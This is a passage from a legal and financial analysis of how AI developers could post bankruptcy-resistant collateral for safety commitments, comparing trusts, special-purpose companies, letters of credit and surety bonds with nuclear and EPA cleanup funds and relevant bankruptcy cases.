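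An outside custodian can cause the same problem, as happened with Prime Trust, a Nevada trust company and subsidiary of Prime Core Technologies that held dollars and cryptocurrency for customers. Prime Trust pooled customers' assets, lost access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and used customers' money to buy replacement coins to meet withdrawals. The group filed for chapter 11 in 2023. Customers claimed the remaining assets, but in 2025 a Delaware bankruptcy judge held that the commingled assets belonged to the estate because the customers could not trace their own property into the pool. The ruling also put customers who had withdrawn money shortly before the filing at risk. Under the reasoning in Begier, they could keep a payment made from their own trust property, but a payment made from the debtor's property could be a preference.

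Prime Trust's customers had chosen a licensed custodian, so a beneficiary should check the account itself as well as the trustee's license. The trustee should hold the fund in a separate account in the trust's name, and the beneficiary should receive statements directly from the institution that holds the assets.

If the trustee deposits $2 billion at a bank and the bank fails, federal deposit insurance covers only $250,000 of it. Treasury bills in a custody account would still belong to the trust.

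### What the trust needs

The trustee should be independent of the developer. *Financial Assurance*, Malone and Winslow's 2018 review of how mining and drilling companies guarantee their cleanup costs, warns that a trust is more likely to be underfunded or mismanaged if the company itself is the trustee. A bank that lends to the developer is not a good choice either, because when the developer gets into trouble, the bank will be worried about its own loan and might claim that it can take the deposit as repayment.

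The trust should also be irrevocable. If the developer can cancel the trust and take the money back, its management can do the same as debtor in possession. State law also generally lets a settlor's creditors reach everything in a revocable trust, so a revocable trust would provide very little protection.

The developer should have no say over how the trustee invests the money or when the trustee pays it out. A developer short of cash might otherwise tell the trustee to buy the developer's own bonds, which would turn the fund back into an unsecured claim against the developer. If the developer could call for the money at any time, its creditors could also argue that the developer still owns it.

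Finally, the agreement has to name a beneficiary. A trust "for the advancement of AI safety" might qualify as a charity, but then a state attorney general would usually be responsible for enforcing it, and might have no interest in a dispute about a testing report. If the trust names a single institute and the institute closes, the money may go back to the settlor, and so to its creditors, so the agreement should also name a successor. Malone and Winslow recommend that the regulator be the only beneficiary of a cleanup trust, which avoids disputes between claimants. A safety trust can likewise have only one beneficiary at a time if the successor has no rights until the first institute closes.

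### The developer's right to a refund

The developer's right to a refund enters the estate and can be worth a lot. Suppose the developer files for bankruptcy with $2 billion in trust and three years of commitments left. If it has a 75 percent chance of complying, the expected refund is $1.5 billion. An investor who wants a 10 percent annual return would pay about $1.1 billion for it today. The creditors can't take the $2 billion out of the trust, but they can have the estate sell the refund right and share the proceeds.

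Such a sale could weaken the collateral even if the money stays in the fund. The people running the developer might release an untested model, because only the investor would lose the refund. The parties could prevent this by making the refund payable only to whoever controls the models and has taken on the safety commitments. A court would have reason to enforce this condition, since it applies whether or not the developer is solvent, but creditors would object that it lowers the price they could get.

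The wording of the refund clause affects how much the developer's creditors can reach. The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, lets a settlor's creditors reach the maximum amount the trustee could distribute to the settlor. If the trustee may return money whenever it thinks fit, that maximum could be the entire fund. If the trustee has no discretion and can return money only on the evaluator's certificate of compliance, nothing is due to the developer until it has complied. A spendthrift clause, which normally keeps a beneficiary's creditors away from a trust, generally does not protect money that a settlor has reserved for itself.

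The trustee should also keep the trust's income in the fund, except what it needs for taxes and expenses. At 4 percent interest, a $2 billion trust would earn $80 million a year. If the agreement entitles the developer to that income, the money will go to the bankruptcy estate after a filing.

The parties could also return the money in stages. For example, a developer that posted $2 billion could get back $500 million after each of four planned models passed its tests. If it failed between the third and fourth releases, its creditors would be fighting over $500 million instead of $2 billion. But the collateral would be smallest when the developer was in trouble and perhaps had its most capable model ready to release. A better schedule might return $200 million after each of the first three models and keep $1.4 billion for the last.

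The contract rule against penalties still applies however carefully the parties draft the refund, so they have to justify the amount of the forfeiture. If a court refuses to enforce part of it, the court may order that part returned to the developer, which by then is bankrupt, so the money would go to its creditors.

### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

Owners of American nuclear reactors have used trusts of this kind for decades. They must eventually dismantle their reactors and clean up the radioactivity, and most of the cost comes after a plant has stopped earning money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires owners to show in advance that they can pay. Their trusts held about $78.7 billion at the end of 2022, according to the agency's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2024).

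Under the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, an owner can deposit the full sum before the reactor starts or pay into a fund over time. Either way, the account must be "segregated from licensee assets and outside the administrative control of the licensee". The trustee must be a government agency or an institution whose trust business a state or federal agency examines. Only an owner that can recover the cost from its customers, usually through regulated electricity rates, may rely entirely on gradual payments. Other owners must cover the amount not yet deposited another way, such as with a guarantee. An AI developer has no customers who are bound to cover its costs, so by this standard it should deposit the whole sum at the start.

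The minimum sum also rises with costs. For a large pressurized water reactor, the most common type, it is $105 million in 1986 dollars. Owners adjust it every year by a factor of at least 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B measure how much the costs of labor, energy and waste burial have risen. A developer's safety collateral could rise with the cost of testing and monitoring in the same way, since a fixed sum would soon be small relative to a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

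The state and federal officials who set electricity rates originally supervised the trusts, so the NRC did not write their terms. After deregulation, some owners no longer had a rate regulator, and the agency adopted its own terms in a rule published in the Federal Register (2002). Some owners objected that no reactor had ever lacked the money for a safe cleanup. The agency exempted owners that still had a rate regulator from most of the rule but kept it for the others. This was a sensible time to act, because protective terms are much easier to write while the owners are solvent.

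Those terms stop an owner without a rate regulator from managing the fund's investments. The trustee may not buy securities of the owner or of any other company that operates a reactor, with limited exceptions for diversified funds. The reason for excluding the whole industry also applies to AI, since a safety trust that held shares in chipmakers and cloud companies would lose value in the same slump that bankrupted the developer.

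Owners must also give the NRC 30 working days' notice before materially changing the trust or, in most cases, before withdrawing money while the reactor is running, and the agency can object. Until the cleanup is complete, the money can go only to decommissioning, the fund's own expenses, or another approved form of financial assurance. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rules separately prohibit diverting the fund to any other purpose without that commission's permission.

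#### The PG&E bankruptcy

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed for chapter 11 in January 2019. Its decommissioning trusts held $1.31 billion for one reactor and $1.71 billion for the other. The NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2019) says that the money was not property of PG&E's estate. This is the regulator's position, not a court ruling. Even an opponent of the company, a spokesman for a group that monitors the plant, agreed that PG&E could not touch the funds, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Despite Bankruptcy Threat, PG&E Progressing with Diablo Shutdown*.

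The trusts kept working during the bankruptcy. In September 2019 the NRC let PG&E withdraw $187.8 million to plan the cleanup, although its rules would ordinarily have allowed only $37.2 million before the reactors closed. PG&E estimated that early planning would save $166.1 million, and the NRC calculated that the trusts would still have more than enough money. The decision was probably reasonable, but it shows that a trust's protection depends on how readily the regulator grants exceptions, and a failing AI developer would have strong reasons to ask for one.

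PG&E was not a severe test of the model, because it was a regulated utility that could ask California to let it collect any shortfall from its customers. It had also been through chapter 11 once before, from 2001 to 2004, as the NRC's *Morning Report for April 13, 2004* (2004) records. An AI developer whose customers can quickly switch to a competitor could not rely on them to cover a shortfall.

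#### The FirstEnergy Solutions bankruptcy

FirstEnergy Solutions' position was closer to an AI developer's, because it sold electricity in competitive markets. It filed for chapter 11 on 31 March 2018, days after announcing that it would close all four of its reactors within three years. The closures would give the trusts less time to grow. RadWaste Monitor reported that an environmental group had already petitioned the NRC to act, saying that the trusts were $350 million short of an estimated $2.1 billion cost.

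The NRC denied the petition. It concluded in *FirstEnergy Corp.; FirstEnergy Solutions; FirstEnergy Nuclear Generation, LLC; FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2019) that the company had met the minimum funding requirement in its 2017 reports. The agency's lawyers were working with the Justice Department to protect the trusts in the bankruptcy court, and the company still had to comply with the funding rules.

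However, the NRC's *Summary of Staff Review and Findings* (2019) found that the funds for two of the company's reactors, Perry and Beaver Valley 1, were too small at the end of 2018. Perry's fund recovered with the markets within a month, but Beaver Valley's did not. The company needed the NRC's permission to transfer its reactor licenses as part of the reorganization, which it granted in December 2019 on the condition that a provisional trust cover Beaver Valley's shortfall.

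The NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and agencies from Ohio and Pennsylvania also objected in court to a reorganization plan that would have released the former parent company from extensive liabilities, and the court rejected it, according to Canary Media's *Coal, nuclear cleanup costs central to FirstEnergy’s rejected bankruptcy plan*. The company left bankruptcy in February 2020 under the name Energy Harbor, as Nuclear News' *FES debuts new name following bankruptcy* (2020) reported.

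The outside trustee protected the money already in the funds, but it took a regulator that controlled the licenses to get the shortfall filled. A private institute could not stop a new owner from running a developer's models, so it should ask for the full amount at the start and keep it in short-term government debt. It should also budget for lawyers, since the Justice Department won't represent it.

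### The EPA's standard trust wording

The EPA goes further than the NRC by requiring owners of hazardous waste sites to copy its trust agreement almost word for word (40 CFR 264.151). In the agreement, the owner and the trustee establish the fund for the EPA's benefit and declare that they intend no third party to have access to it except as the agreement provides. The trust is irrevocable, and an EPA official must sign any amendment. If the owner no longer exists, the trustee and the EPA can amend or end the trust.

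The owner of a nuclear plant gives notice of a withdrawal, and the trustee may pay unless the NRC objects in time. Under the EPA's wording, the trustee pays for cleanup or refunds money to the owner only as the EPA directs in writing. If officials don't respond in time, money may leave the nuclear fund but not the EPA fund. A safety trust should use the EPA's approach, because an evaluator may well miss a deadline during a chaotic bankruptcy.

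The EPA's wording is less helpful on refunds, because when the trust ends, whatever is left after expenses goes to the owner, and the agreement names no other recipient. That is reasonable for a landfill, where the EPA can keep the trust open until the work is done. A safety trust should keep the certificate requirement even when it ends.

| Term | Nuclear trust | EPA trust | Suggested safety trust |
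|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Government agency or regulated institution | Regulated institution with trust powers | Regulated institution that does not lend to the developer |
| Payments | Allowed if the NRC does not object in time | Only on the EPA's written direction | Only on the evaluator's certificate |
| Amendments | The NRC can block them | The EPA must sign | The beneficiary must sign |
| Investments | No securities of reactor operators, with limited exceptions | No securities of the site's owner or operator, unless government-issued | Short-term Treasury debt |
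| Refund | After the cleanup is complete | When the EPA directs, or when the trust ends | When the evaluator certifies compliance |

### Special-purpose companies

A developer could instead put the money in a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold certain assets or carry out one transaction. Lenders have used such companies for decades to keep a building or a pool of loans away from the parent business's creditors. A company is a separate legal person, so if the developer goes bankrupt, its estate includes its shares in the company but not the company's assets.

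To preserve that separation, the company promises to keep its own bank accounts and records, pay its own bills, deal with the developer on commercial terms, and neither borrow money nor guarantee anyone else's debts. These promises are called separateness covenants. The company's charter usually requires an independent director to approve any bankruptcy filing.

The covenants matter because a court can sometimes merge related companies into a single estate, which lawyers call substantive consolidation. The leading case is *In re Owens Corning* (2005). Banks had lent the building materials company $2 billion and obtained guarantees from its subsidiaries. When asbestos claims bankrupted the group, it proposed a plan that treated all the companies as one, which would have made the guarantees worthless. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, rejected the consolidation.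 It held that anyone seeking consolidation over creditors' objections must prove either that the companies ignored their separateness so much before the bankruptcy filing that creditors relied on this and treated them as one, or that their affairs are so tangled after the filing that separating them would hurt every creditor.

A safety company with one account and no business should easily survive this test. It would be at more risk if the developer's finance staff ran it and occasionally borrowed from it to pay wages. Some courts outside the Third Circuit have used looser tests, so the parties have good reason to keep the company's affairs simple.

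#### Who can put the company into bankruptcy

A more likely problem is that the developer puts the separate company into bankruptcy too. In 2009, the shopping mall owner General Growth Properties did this with many of its special-purpose subsidiaries, including some whose malls were profitable and whose mortgage payments were up to date. The parent had replaced several subsidiaries' independent managers shortly before the filing. Lenders asked the New York bankruptcy court to dismiss the subsidiaries' cases, but the judge refused. He held that the managers of a solvent subsidiary owed their duties to the subsidiary and its shareholders, and could consider the interests of the whole group. He also allowed the group to use the subsidiaries' cash, with some protection for the lenders.

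The judge did not consolidate the companies, so they remained legally separate. But that would do little to reassure a beneficiary if the automatic stay covered the safety company and the developer was asking to borrow its $2 billion.

The beneficiary might try to prevent a bankruptcy filing by demanding a veto. In *In re Intervention Energy Holdings* (2016), a lender to an oil and gas company had obtained one of the company's more than 22 million ownership units, along with a rule that every owner must consent to a bankruptcy filing. The company filed without the lender's consent, and a Delaware bankruptcy judge allowed the case to proceed, holding that federal public policy does not let a creditor block a filing through a token stake. Two years later, the Fifth Circuit upheld a veto by a shareholder that had made a real $15 million investment in a car rental company. An institute that pays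 a dollar for its share would be in a position much closer to that of the oil company's lender.

An independent director is a more dependable safeguard, provided that the developer cannot replace the director. The simplest way to ensure this is for someone else, such as an independent trust, to own the company, because the developer then has no power to appoint the board. If the developer holds the shares, they enter its bankruptcy estate and the debtor in possession can vote them.

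### AI compute already uses these companies

Investors in AI infrastructure are familiar with this structure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company that is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, and the chips serve as collateral. Five other project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic's use.

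These companies protect the lenders. If Anthropic went bankrupt, it would ordinarily not own the chips, so its other creditors would have fewer assets to share. A safety company would use the same legal separation to benefit an institute or regulator. A developer that has accepted these arrangements for its lenders therefore can't easily claim that they are too complicated for its safety commitments.

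Besides separation, the lenders had Broadcom's promise to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion, if Anthropic stops paying and the chips don't sell for enough. The main part of that supported debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion of chip debt, which Broadcom doesn't support, pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI points out that the difference also reflects the order of repayment, since the unsupported lenders are repaid last. Even so, experienced investors accepted less interest in return for a promise from a stronger company. A safety company would need a similar promise if it held chips or claims on the developer instead of Treasury bills.

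### When a company adds anything to a trust

If the collateral is cash, holding it in a separate company usually adds cost and risk compared with a trust. A company needs directors, accounts and tax returns, and it can file for bankruptcy. An ordinary trust that only holds and pays out money generally can't file, because only business trusts are eligible under the Bankruptcy Code. A trust also has no shares for the developer's estate to vote and no board for the developer to replace.

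A company is useful when someone has to operate the collateral. Suppose a developer promises independent testing and backs the promise with a cluster of chips that the institute can use if the developer skips a test. Somebody has to rent space for the cluster, buy electricity, hire engineers and insure the equipment. A trustee bank is unlikely to want to do this, and a trust that ran the cluster as a business might become eligible for bankruptcy. A company can sign the contracts and confine any liabilities to its own assets.

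A separate company could also help if several developers wanted to share one testing facility, because each could fund a defined part of the company's budget. But the company's suppliers would then have claims on its assets, so the developers should keep the forfeitable cash in separate trusts, where the company's unpaid bills could not reduce it. An independent trust could own the company's shares and pay its budget, which would put the chips out of the developers' control without exposing the cash to the company's creditors.

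## Letters of credit

A developer that doesn't want to lock up $2 billion in a trust can instead get a standby letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay when it receives specified documents. If the developer keeps its own promise, nobody presents the documents and the letter expires unused.

### Three relationships and the independence principle

A letter of credit involves three separate relationships. The safety agreement between the developer and the beneficiary contains the commitment and the forfeiture. The developer, whom bankers call the applicant, also signs a reimbursement agreement with the bank, promising to pay a fee and repay whatever the bank pays out. The letter is the bank's promise to the beneficiary.

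Lawyers call the separation between the three agreements the independence principle. Under section 5-103(d) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which Trans-Lex's *U.C.C.* (1995) reproduces, the bank's duties to the beneficiary do not depend on what happens under the other two agreements. The bank must pay when the beneficiary presents proper documents, even if the developer denies the breach, stops paying the bank's fees or files for bankruptcy.

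An ordinary guarantor has more grounds to refuse payment than the issuer of a letter of credit. According to the official comment in the D.C. Code, a guarantor can often rely on the debtor's own defenses, but the issuer cannot, even if the beneficiary broke the underlying contract. The developer can still sue the beneficiary afterwards, but the beneficiary holds the money during the dispute.

### Why a bankruptcy filing does not normally stop payment

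In *Page v. First National Bank of Maryland* (1982), a partnership that owned a Washington hotel filed for chapter 11 together with its general partner, Virginia Page. Four days later, one of its lenders presented a $500,000 letter of credit to the bank that had issued it. The debtors had secured their duty to repay the bank with a $100,000 certificate of deposit and a mortgage on Page's home. The bankruptcy court blocked payment, partly because it thought payment would violate the automatic stay.

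The federal district court reversed, holding that the bank would be paying with its own money, so the estate would lose no property. The bank would then have a claim against the debtors, but the stay would prevent it from enforcing it. Payment also would not create a new lien, because the bank had obtained its liens before the filing. The court thought the bank should bear "the possible adverse consequences of a penurious debtor", since the lender had asked for a letter of credit to avoid that risk.

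In the earlier example, the developer had $20 billion to pay $100 billion of unsecured claims. If the beneficiary of the $1 billion forfeiture has a letter of credit, it collects the full $1 billion from the bank. The bank takes its place as a creditor, recovers $200 million at 20 cents on the dollar, and loses $800 million. The other creditors are no worse off. But if the developer had pledged $1 billion of its cash to the bank, the bank could eventually take that cash, leaving $19 billion for the other $99 billion of claims. The $800 million loss would then fall on the other creditors, so they have much more reason to attack a letter backed by the developer's cash.

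A Florida bankruptcy judge had accepted a similar objection in *Twist Cap, Inc. v. Southeast Bank of Tampa* (1979). The debtor's suppliers held three letters of credit worth $85,000 in total, and the bank had a lien on the debtor's property. The judge reasoned that payment would let two unsecured creditors collect ahead of the rest at the estate's expense. Moringiello writes in *Silencing the Loose Cannon* that the decision "shocked the financial world", because a letter of credit is of little use if the applicant's bankruptcy can stop payment.

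The ruling in Twist Cap was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judge refused to dismiss the debtor's lawsuit and blocked payment while the suit was pending, but he expressly left open whether the debtor could stop payment permanently. He also applied the Bankruptcy Act, which the Bankruptcy Code has since replaced.

Later courts mostly rejected his reasoning. In *Planes, Inc. v. Fairchild Aircraft Corp.* (1983), a Georgia bankruptcy judge declined to follow it and refused to block payment on a $500,000 letter that would expire four days after the hearing. The debtor argued that payment would leave the bank without enough collateral and prompt it to seize property the business needed. The judge replied that the stay would protect the property. Another Florida court allowed payment in *L.B.G. Properties, Inc. v. Chisholm Realty Co.*, and a New York court found no legal authority to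 stop it in *Elegant Merchandising, Inc. v. Republic National Bank*. A beneficiary can therefore expect to collect after a filing, but it should have enough money to survive a delay. The lender in *Page* waited almost four months for the district court's decision, and the bank had agreed to the order blocking payment.

### When courts look past independence

The strongest challenge to independence has come from landlord cases. Courts generally count a cash security deposit toward the Bankruptcy Code's limit on a landlord's claim for future rent. Landlords with letters of credit argued that the limit didn't apply to money from a bank. *Are Letters of Credit Covered by the Landlords Cap*, an article by a lawyer for one of these landlords, compares four appellate decisions from 2003 to 2005 and finds no consistent theory in them.

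The Third Circuit counted a letter of credit toward the limit because the parties had intended it as a security deposit. The Ninth Circuit's bankruptcy appellate panel did the same because the tenant had pledged a certificate of deposit for the full amount, so the estate lost a dollar for every dollar the landlord drew. The Ninth Circuit later reached the same result in a similar case. But the Fifth Circuit let a landlord keep more than the limit, reasoning that the limit applies to claims against the estate and the landlord had not filed one.

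A safety forfeiture has no comparable dollar limit, but creditors could cite the landlord cases to argue that a beneficiary shouldn't avoid the low priority that section 726 gives penalties by collecting from a bank. The safety agreement should therefore not describe the letter as a "deposit". A beneficiary that has collected everything it is owed should think carefully before filing a claim for anything else, since the Fifth Circuit's reasoning protects those who stay out of the bankruptcy.

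The bank also risks not being fully reimbursed. Judge Klein, concurring in the appellate panel's decision, would have treated the bank like a guarantor, which can recover from the estate only what the landlord could have claimed. If a court extended his approach to penalties, the bank's claim for reimbursement might rank as low as the forfeiture. A careful bank will consider this risk when deciding how much collateral to demand.

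#### Keeping the money after the bank has paid

A letter of credit's independence from the underlying contract protects the payment, but the safety agreement still determines how much of the money the beneficiary may keep. Wunnicke quotes a 1997 Sixth Circuit decision that distinguishes stopping a payment from bringing "an action on the underlying contract".

S-Tran Holdings, a trucking group, had given its insurer $3.5 million in letters of credit and some additional cash. The insurer drew on the letters a week before the group filed for bankruptcy, paid about $2 million in claims, and kept about $1.6 million in reserve. According to a summary by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a Delaware bankruptcy judge held that the proceeds as a whole did not belong to the estate, but that any excess over what the insurer was entitled to did. vLex's *Exploring The Boundaries Of The 'Independence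 Principle'* describes an earlier case in which the Eleventh Circuit ordered another beneficiary to turn over proceeds from a letter of credit.

This is a serious problem for a large safety forfeiture, because the developer's estate will demand back whatever part it considers an unenforceable penalty. A testing institute that had already drawn the money would be better off than one that had to file a claim, because the estate would have to sue to get the money back. But the institute could not safely spend the disputed money until the lawsuit ended.

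The parties should decide in advance who receives any excess, because courts disagree about whether the bank or the developer should get it if the agreement doesn't specify. Klein and Penton (2024), in *U.S. Bankruptcy Code's Effect on Letter of Credit Parties Simplified*, suggest that the bank require the beneficiary to return it to the bank. This would reduce the bank's potential loss and might make the letter easier to obtain.

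The estate can also sometimes recover a payment as an indirect preference if the developer obtained and secured the letter shortly before bankruptcy to cover an existing debt.

### Choosing the documents

Under section 5-108 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the bank must pay if the beneficiary's set of documents appears "on its face strictly to comply" with the letter of credit. If it doesn't, the bank must normally refuse.

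The letter should therefore require a document for every condition. Suppose a letter makes payment due "if the developer releases a model before testing" but doesn't specify a document to prove it. The bank must ignore that condition, so the institute could collect without showing that any breach had occurred. The requirement should also be in the letter itself, because if only the reimbursement agreement requires an evaluator's certificate, the bank may have to pay without one and then face a lawsuit from the developer.

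A certificate is much better than a court judgment as the required document. The automatic stay would halt a lawsuit against the developer, so requiring a judgment would bring back the delay the letter was supposed to avoid.

In *Printing Department, Inc. v. Xerox Corp.* (1981), Xerox held a $6,000 letter of credit that required it to certify in writing that a customer had defaulted and had not paid the amount due. A week after the customer filed for chapter 11, Xerox presented its documents and the bank paid. The Virginia bankruptcy court held that Xerox had not violated the automatic stay because it had enforced its separate contract with the bank.

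For safety collateral, the evaluator named in the safety agreement, or the agreed substitute, would sign the certificate. The certificate might state that the developer released the model on a given date and that the evaluator had not delivered its signed report by then. The parties should attach the certificate's exact wording to the letter, so the evaluator only has to fill in the names and dates.

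The certificate should not depend on the beneficiary first acting against the developer. Klein and Penton warn that the stay might prevent a beneficiary from declaring a default or ending a contract after the filing. Some courts treat a notice of default as only informational, but the safety agreement can avoid the dispute by making the breach effective without notice.

The letter can also let the beneficiary draw when the collateral itself is at risk. In those cases nobody has proved a breach, so a trust should hold the money until the safety commitment ends. The parties can set up the trust, initially empty, when the bank issues the letter, as the EPA requires when the owner of a hazardous waste site uses a letter of credit.

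| Event | Document for the bank | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer breaches the commitment | The evaluator's certificate in the attached wording | To the beneficiary |
| The bank gives notice that it will not renew | The beneficiary's statement that it has no acceptable replacement | Into the trust |
| The bank's credit rating falls below the agreed minimum | The beneficiary's statement of the new rating and that it has no acceptable replacement | Into the trust |
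| The developer files for bankruptcy | The beneficiary's statement giving the court and case number | Into the trust |

Klein and Penton report that most courts allow a draw on a letter of credit even if bankruptcy is the only default, although American law generally won't enforce a forfeiture caused by a bankruptcy filing. According to the ICC's summary of a shipbuilder's case, the judge reasoned that the letter was not an agreement "of the debtor", but thought the rule against such forfeitures could still matter indirectly through the underlying agreement. Some other courts have also given that rule some weight. Moving the money into a trust is easier to defend than giving it to the beneficiary outright, because the developer can still earn it back.

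#### Defective documents

Xerox first tried to draw on its letter of credit about two weeks before the customer's bankruptcy, but the issuing bank rejected the attempt as inadequate or insufficient. Xerox was able to try again because the letter had not expired.

A bank has a reasonable time to examine documents, up to the end of the seventh business day after it receives them. If it refuses to pay, it must list the defects by that deadline, and it generally can't raise others later. A beneficiary that presents its documents a month before expiry therefore has time to correct a wrong date or a missing signature, which it may not have if it waits until the last day. The beneficiary should also check where the bank accepts documents and whether it must present the original letter.

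#### The fraud exception

A bank can refuse to pay on documents that appear correct if one is forged or materially fraudulent, or if payment would help the beneficiary commit a material fraud. Under section 5-109, a court can block payment on these grounds only if the developer is more likely than not to prove its allegation. The court must also make sure that the beneficiary is adequately protected against any loss from the delay.

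An honest dispute about the quality of a safety test should not meet this standard. It would be different if the evaluator certified that it had delivered no report when it had signed and sent one. A certificate limited to dates protects both sides, because an honest evaluator can easily defend it and the developer can easily disprove a false one. The bank may not be neutral in such a dispute, since it would rather not pay if the developer can't repay it.

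### Renewal and expiry

One important weakness of a letter of credit is that it becomes worthless if nobody draws on it before it expires, whereas money in a trust stays there until someone authorizes its release.

Banks often issue letters for one year at a time, while a safety commitment may last five years. Klein and Penton recommend that the letter renew automatically unless the bank gives notice, and that the beneficiary be able to draw after receiving that notice. Alternatively, the letter could have a single expiry date well after the developer's last obligation ends.

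The beneficiary should not rely on the developer's promise to arrange a renewal. After the developer files for bankruptcy, the stay may prevent the beneficiary from enforcing the promise, and the developer may be able to reject the agreement that contains it. The developer also can't force the bank to continue providing credit. Wunnicke explains that section 365(c)(2) of the Bankruptcy Code prevents a trustee from assuming a contract to provide credit, and that Congress considered letters of credit to be such contracts.

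The notice of non-renewal can also reach the wrong person. *Letters of Credit in Bankruptcy* (Stover and Bachrach, 2022) warns surety companies that banks sometimes send the notice to an underwriter or somebody else, so the person handling the case doesn't learn of it in time. A safety institute should name at least two recipients, require 90 days' notice, and ask the bank each quarter whether it plans to renew.

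If the bank declines to renew, the beneficiary should normally draw the full amount before the letter expires. Stover and Bachrach, both lawyers, describe a surety that held $5 million from such a letter after its client went bankrupt, though the surety had used only about $1 million. The bankruptcy trustee tried to recover the money but failed. Stover and Bachrach argue that the letter's purpose continues for as long as the surety might still have to pay. A safety agreement should likewise state that the beneficiary may hold the proceeds until the commitment ends, even if the developer has not yet broken it.

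If the full amount is drawn, the developer must immediately repay the bank $2 billion, and a developer short of cash might have to file for bankruptcy. The bank is also most likely to refuse renewal when the developer is struggling. A developer could reduce this risk by negotiating a letter that lasts for the whole commitment, although it would probably pay more for it.

A court order can also remain in force after a letter expires. In Page, the bank agreed to suspend the expiry date while the court considered the case. The letter should make this suspension automatic, since a beneficiary with only four days left, as in Planes, could otherwise win its case after the letter had expired.

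### When the issuing bank fails

A letter of credit replaces the risk that the developer fails with the risk that the bank fails. The Bankruptcy Code does not apply to a failed American bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually becomes its receiver and can repudiate contracts it considers burdensome.

The insurer in *Lexon Insurance Company v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2021) lost nearly $10 million of protection this way. Lexon had guaranteed an oil company's obligations under offshore leases and held two letters of credit from First NBC Bank in New Orleans. The letters renewed automatically, and Lexon could draw on them whenever it judged it needed the money to protect itself against possible claims. Regulators closed the bank in April 2017. The FDIC wrote to Lexon in June and August, strongly suggesting that it protect itself and find another bank, but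 Lexon neither drew on the letters nor replaced them. The FDIC repudiated them in September, 153 days after the closure.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the repudiation and awarded Lexon nothing. Federal law limited Lexon's damages to the actual losses it had suffered by the date the FDIC became receiver, and nobody had yet demanded payment from Lexon. The beneficiary of safety collateral would often be in the same position, because it has no loss until the developer breaks its promise.

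A letter of credit sometimes survives the issuing bank's failure. Warren (2023), in *Letters Of Credit In U.S. Bank Failures*, explains that the FDIC usually sells much of a failed bank's business to another bank. Under the FDIC's standard contract, the buyer takes over standby letters issued in connection with the loans or other assets it buys, but not standalone letters. The FDIC used these terms for Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in 2023. A beneficiary is therefore safer if the developer obtains the letter under a credit line that another bank would want to buy.

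The safety agreement should also set a minimum credit rating for the bank and require the developer to find a replacement if the bank's rating falls below it. The letter itself must allow the beneficiary to draw if no replacement arrives, because the developer's promise to find one may be unenforceable in bankruptcy. But a downgrade can come too late. Moody's downgraded Silicon Valley Bank's parent on 8 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank two days later. Even a beneficiary that presented its documents on the day of the downgrade might not have received the money before the bank closed.

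Using several banks is safer for a large sum. Four letters of $500 million each from unrelated banks would leave $1.5 billion in place if one bank failed. Alternatively, a second bank can confirm the letter, meaning it makes its own promise to pay the beneficiary. Either arrangement would make the collateral more expensive.

### What the bank will charge

Banks negotiate their fees privately, and the fee depends on how likely the developer is to repay. A letter costs roughly L · [f + k(b − i)] a year, where L is the amount of the letter, f is the bank's annual fee rate, k is the share of the letter the developer must back with cash, b is the developer's borrowing rate and i is the interest rate it earns on the pledged cash.

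Suppose, for illustration, that the bank charges 1 percent a year for a $2 billion letter. With no cash backing, the letter would cost $20 million a year. If the developer had to pledge the full $2 billion in cash, it couldn't use that money to avoid borrowing. Assume the cash earns 4 percent and borrowing costs 8.5 percent, the rate on the riskier part of the debt for Anthropic's chips. Pledging the cash would then add $90 million a year, for a total of $110 million. A trust would cost about $90 million a year on the same assumptions, plus the trustee's fees.

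Banks have good reasons to demand cash from an AI developer. Klein and Penton advise a bank worried about a customer's finances to obtain full collateral by the time it issues the letter, since collateral taken later could be a preference. A bank might refuse to issue OpenAI a large unsecured letter because the company burns a lot of cash and has no credit rating, even though it has ample liquid funds.

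Federal lending limits also restrict the size of the letter a bank can issue. A national bank can generally extend one borrower unsecured credit worth no more than 15 percent of the bank's capital and surplus, and standby letters count toward that limit. A bank therefore needs more than $13 billion of capital and surplus to issue an unsecured $2 billion letter, even if it has lent the developer nothing else. Credit fully secured by a deposit at the bank is exempt, which gives a smaller bank another reason to ask for cash collateral.

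Anthropic would probably have more choice. It already has a credit line, and banks often let customers use part of one for letters of credit. More than 20 banks worked on its stock market listing, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and some might share the exposure to keep an important client. The best time to ask is when a developer has plenty of cash and banks are competing for its business. If every bank still insists on full cash backing, the developer should put the cash in a trust instead, to avoid the bank's fee and the risk that the FDIC repudiates the letter.

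## Surety bonds and insurance

If banks insist on full cash backing for a letter of credit, a surety company may accept less. W&T Offshore, an American oil producer, had $463.3 million of surety bonds at the end of 2024 and spent $7.5 million on its bonds that year. At that rate, about 1.6 percent, a $2 billion bond would cost an AI developer $32 million a year, compared with $110 million for the cash-backed letter in the earlier example. But a surety can usually ask for cash later, and several of W&T's sureties did.

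The surety promises to pay or perform up to a limit, called the penal sum, and the developer, as principal, stays liable throughout. The developer also signs an indemnity agreement, promising to pay the surety's premiums and repay whatever the surety pays out. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Surety Bonds Compared to LCs* points out that an insurer normally can't recover its losses from its customer and has to cover them from premiums. A surety is closer to a lender because it expects to be repaid.

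The indemnity agreement often lets the surety demand collateral as well. In *Lighthouse Resources Inc. v. Atlantic Specialty Ins. Co* (Goldblatt, 2026), a mining company had agreed to post collateral in whatever amount its surety chose "in its sole and absolute discretion". The surety could keep the collateral until it had conclusive evidence that its liability had ended without loss.

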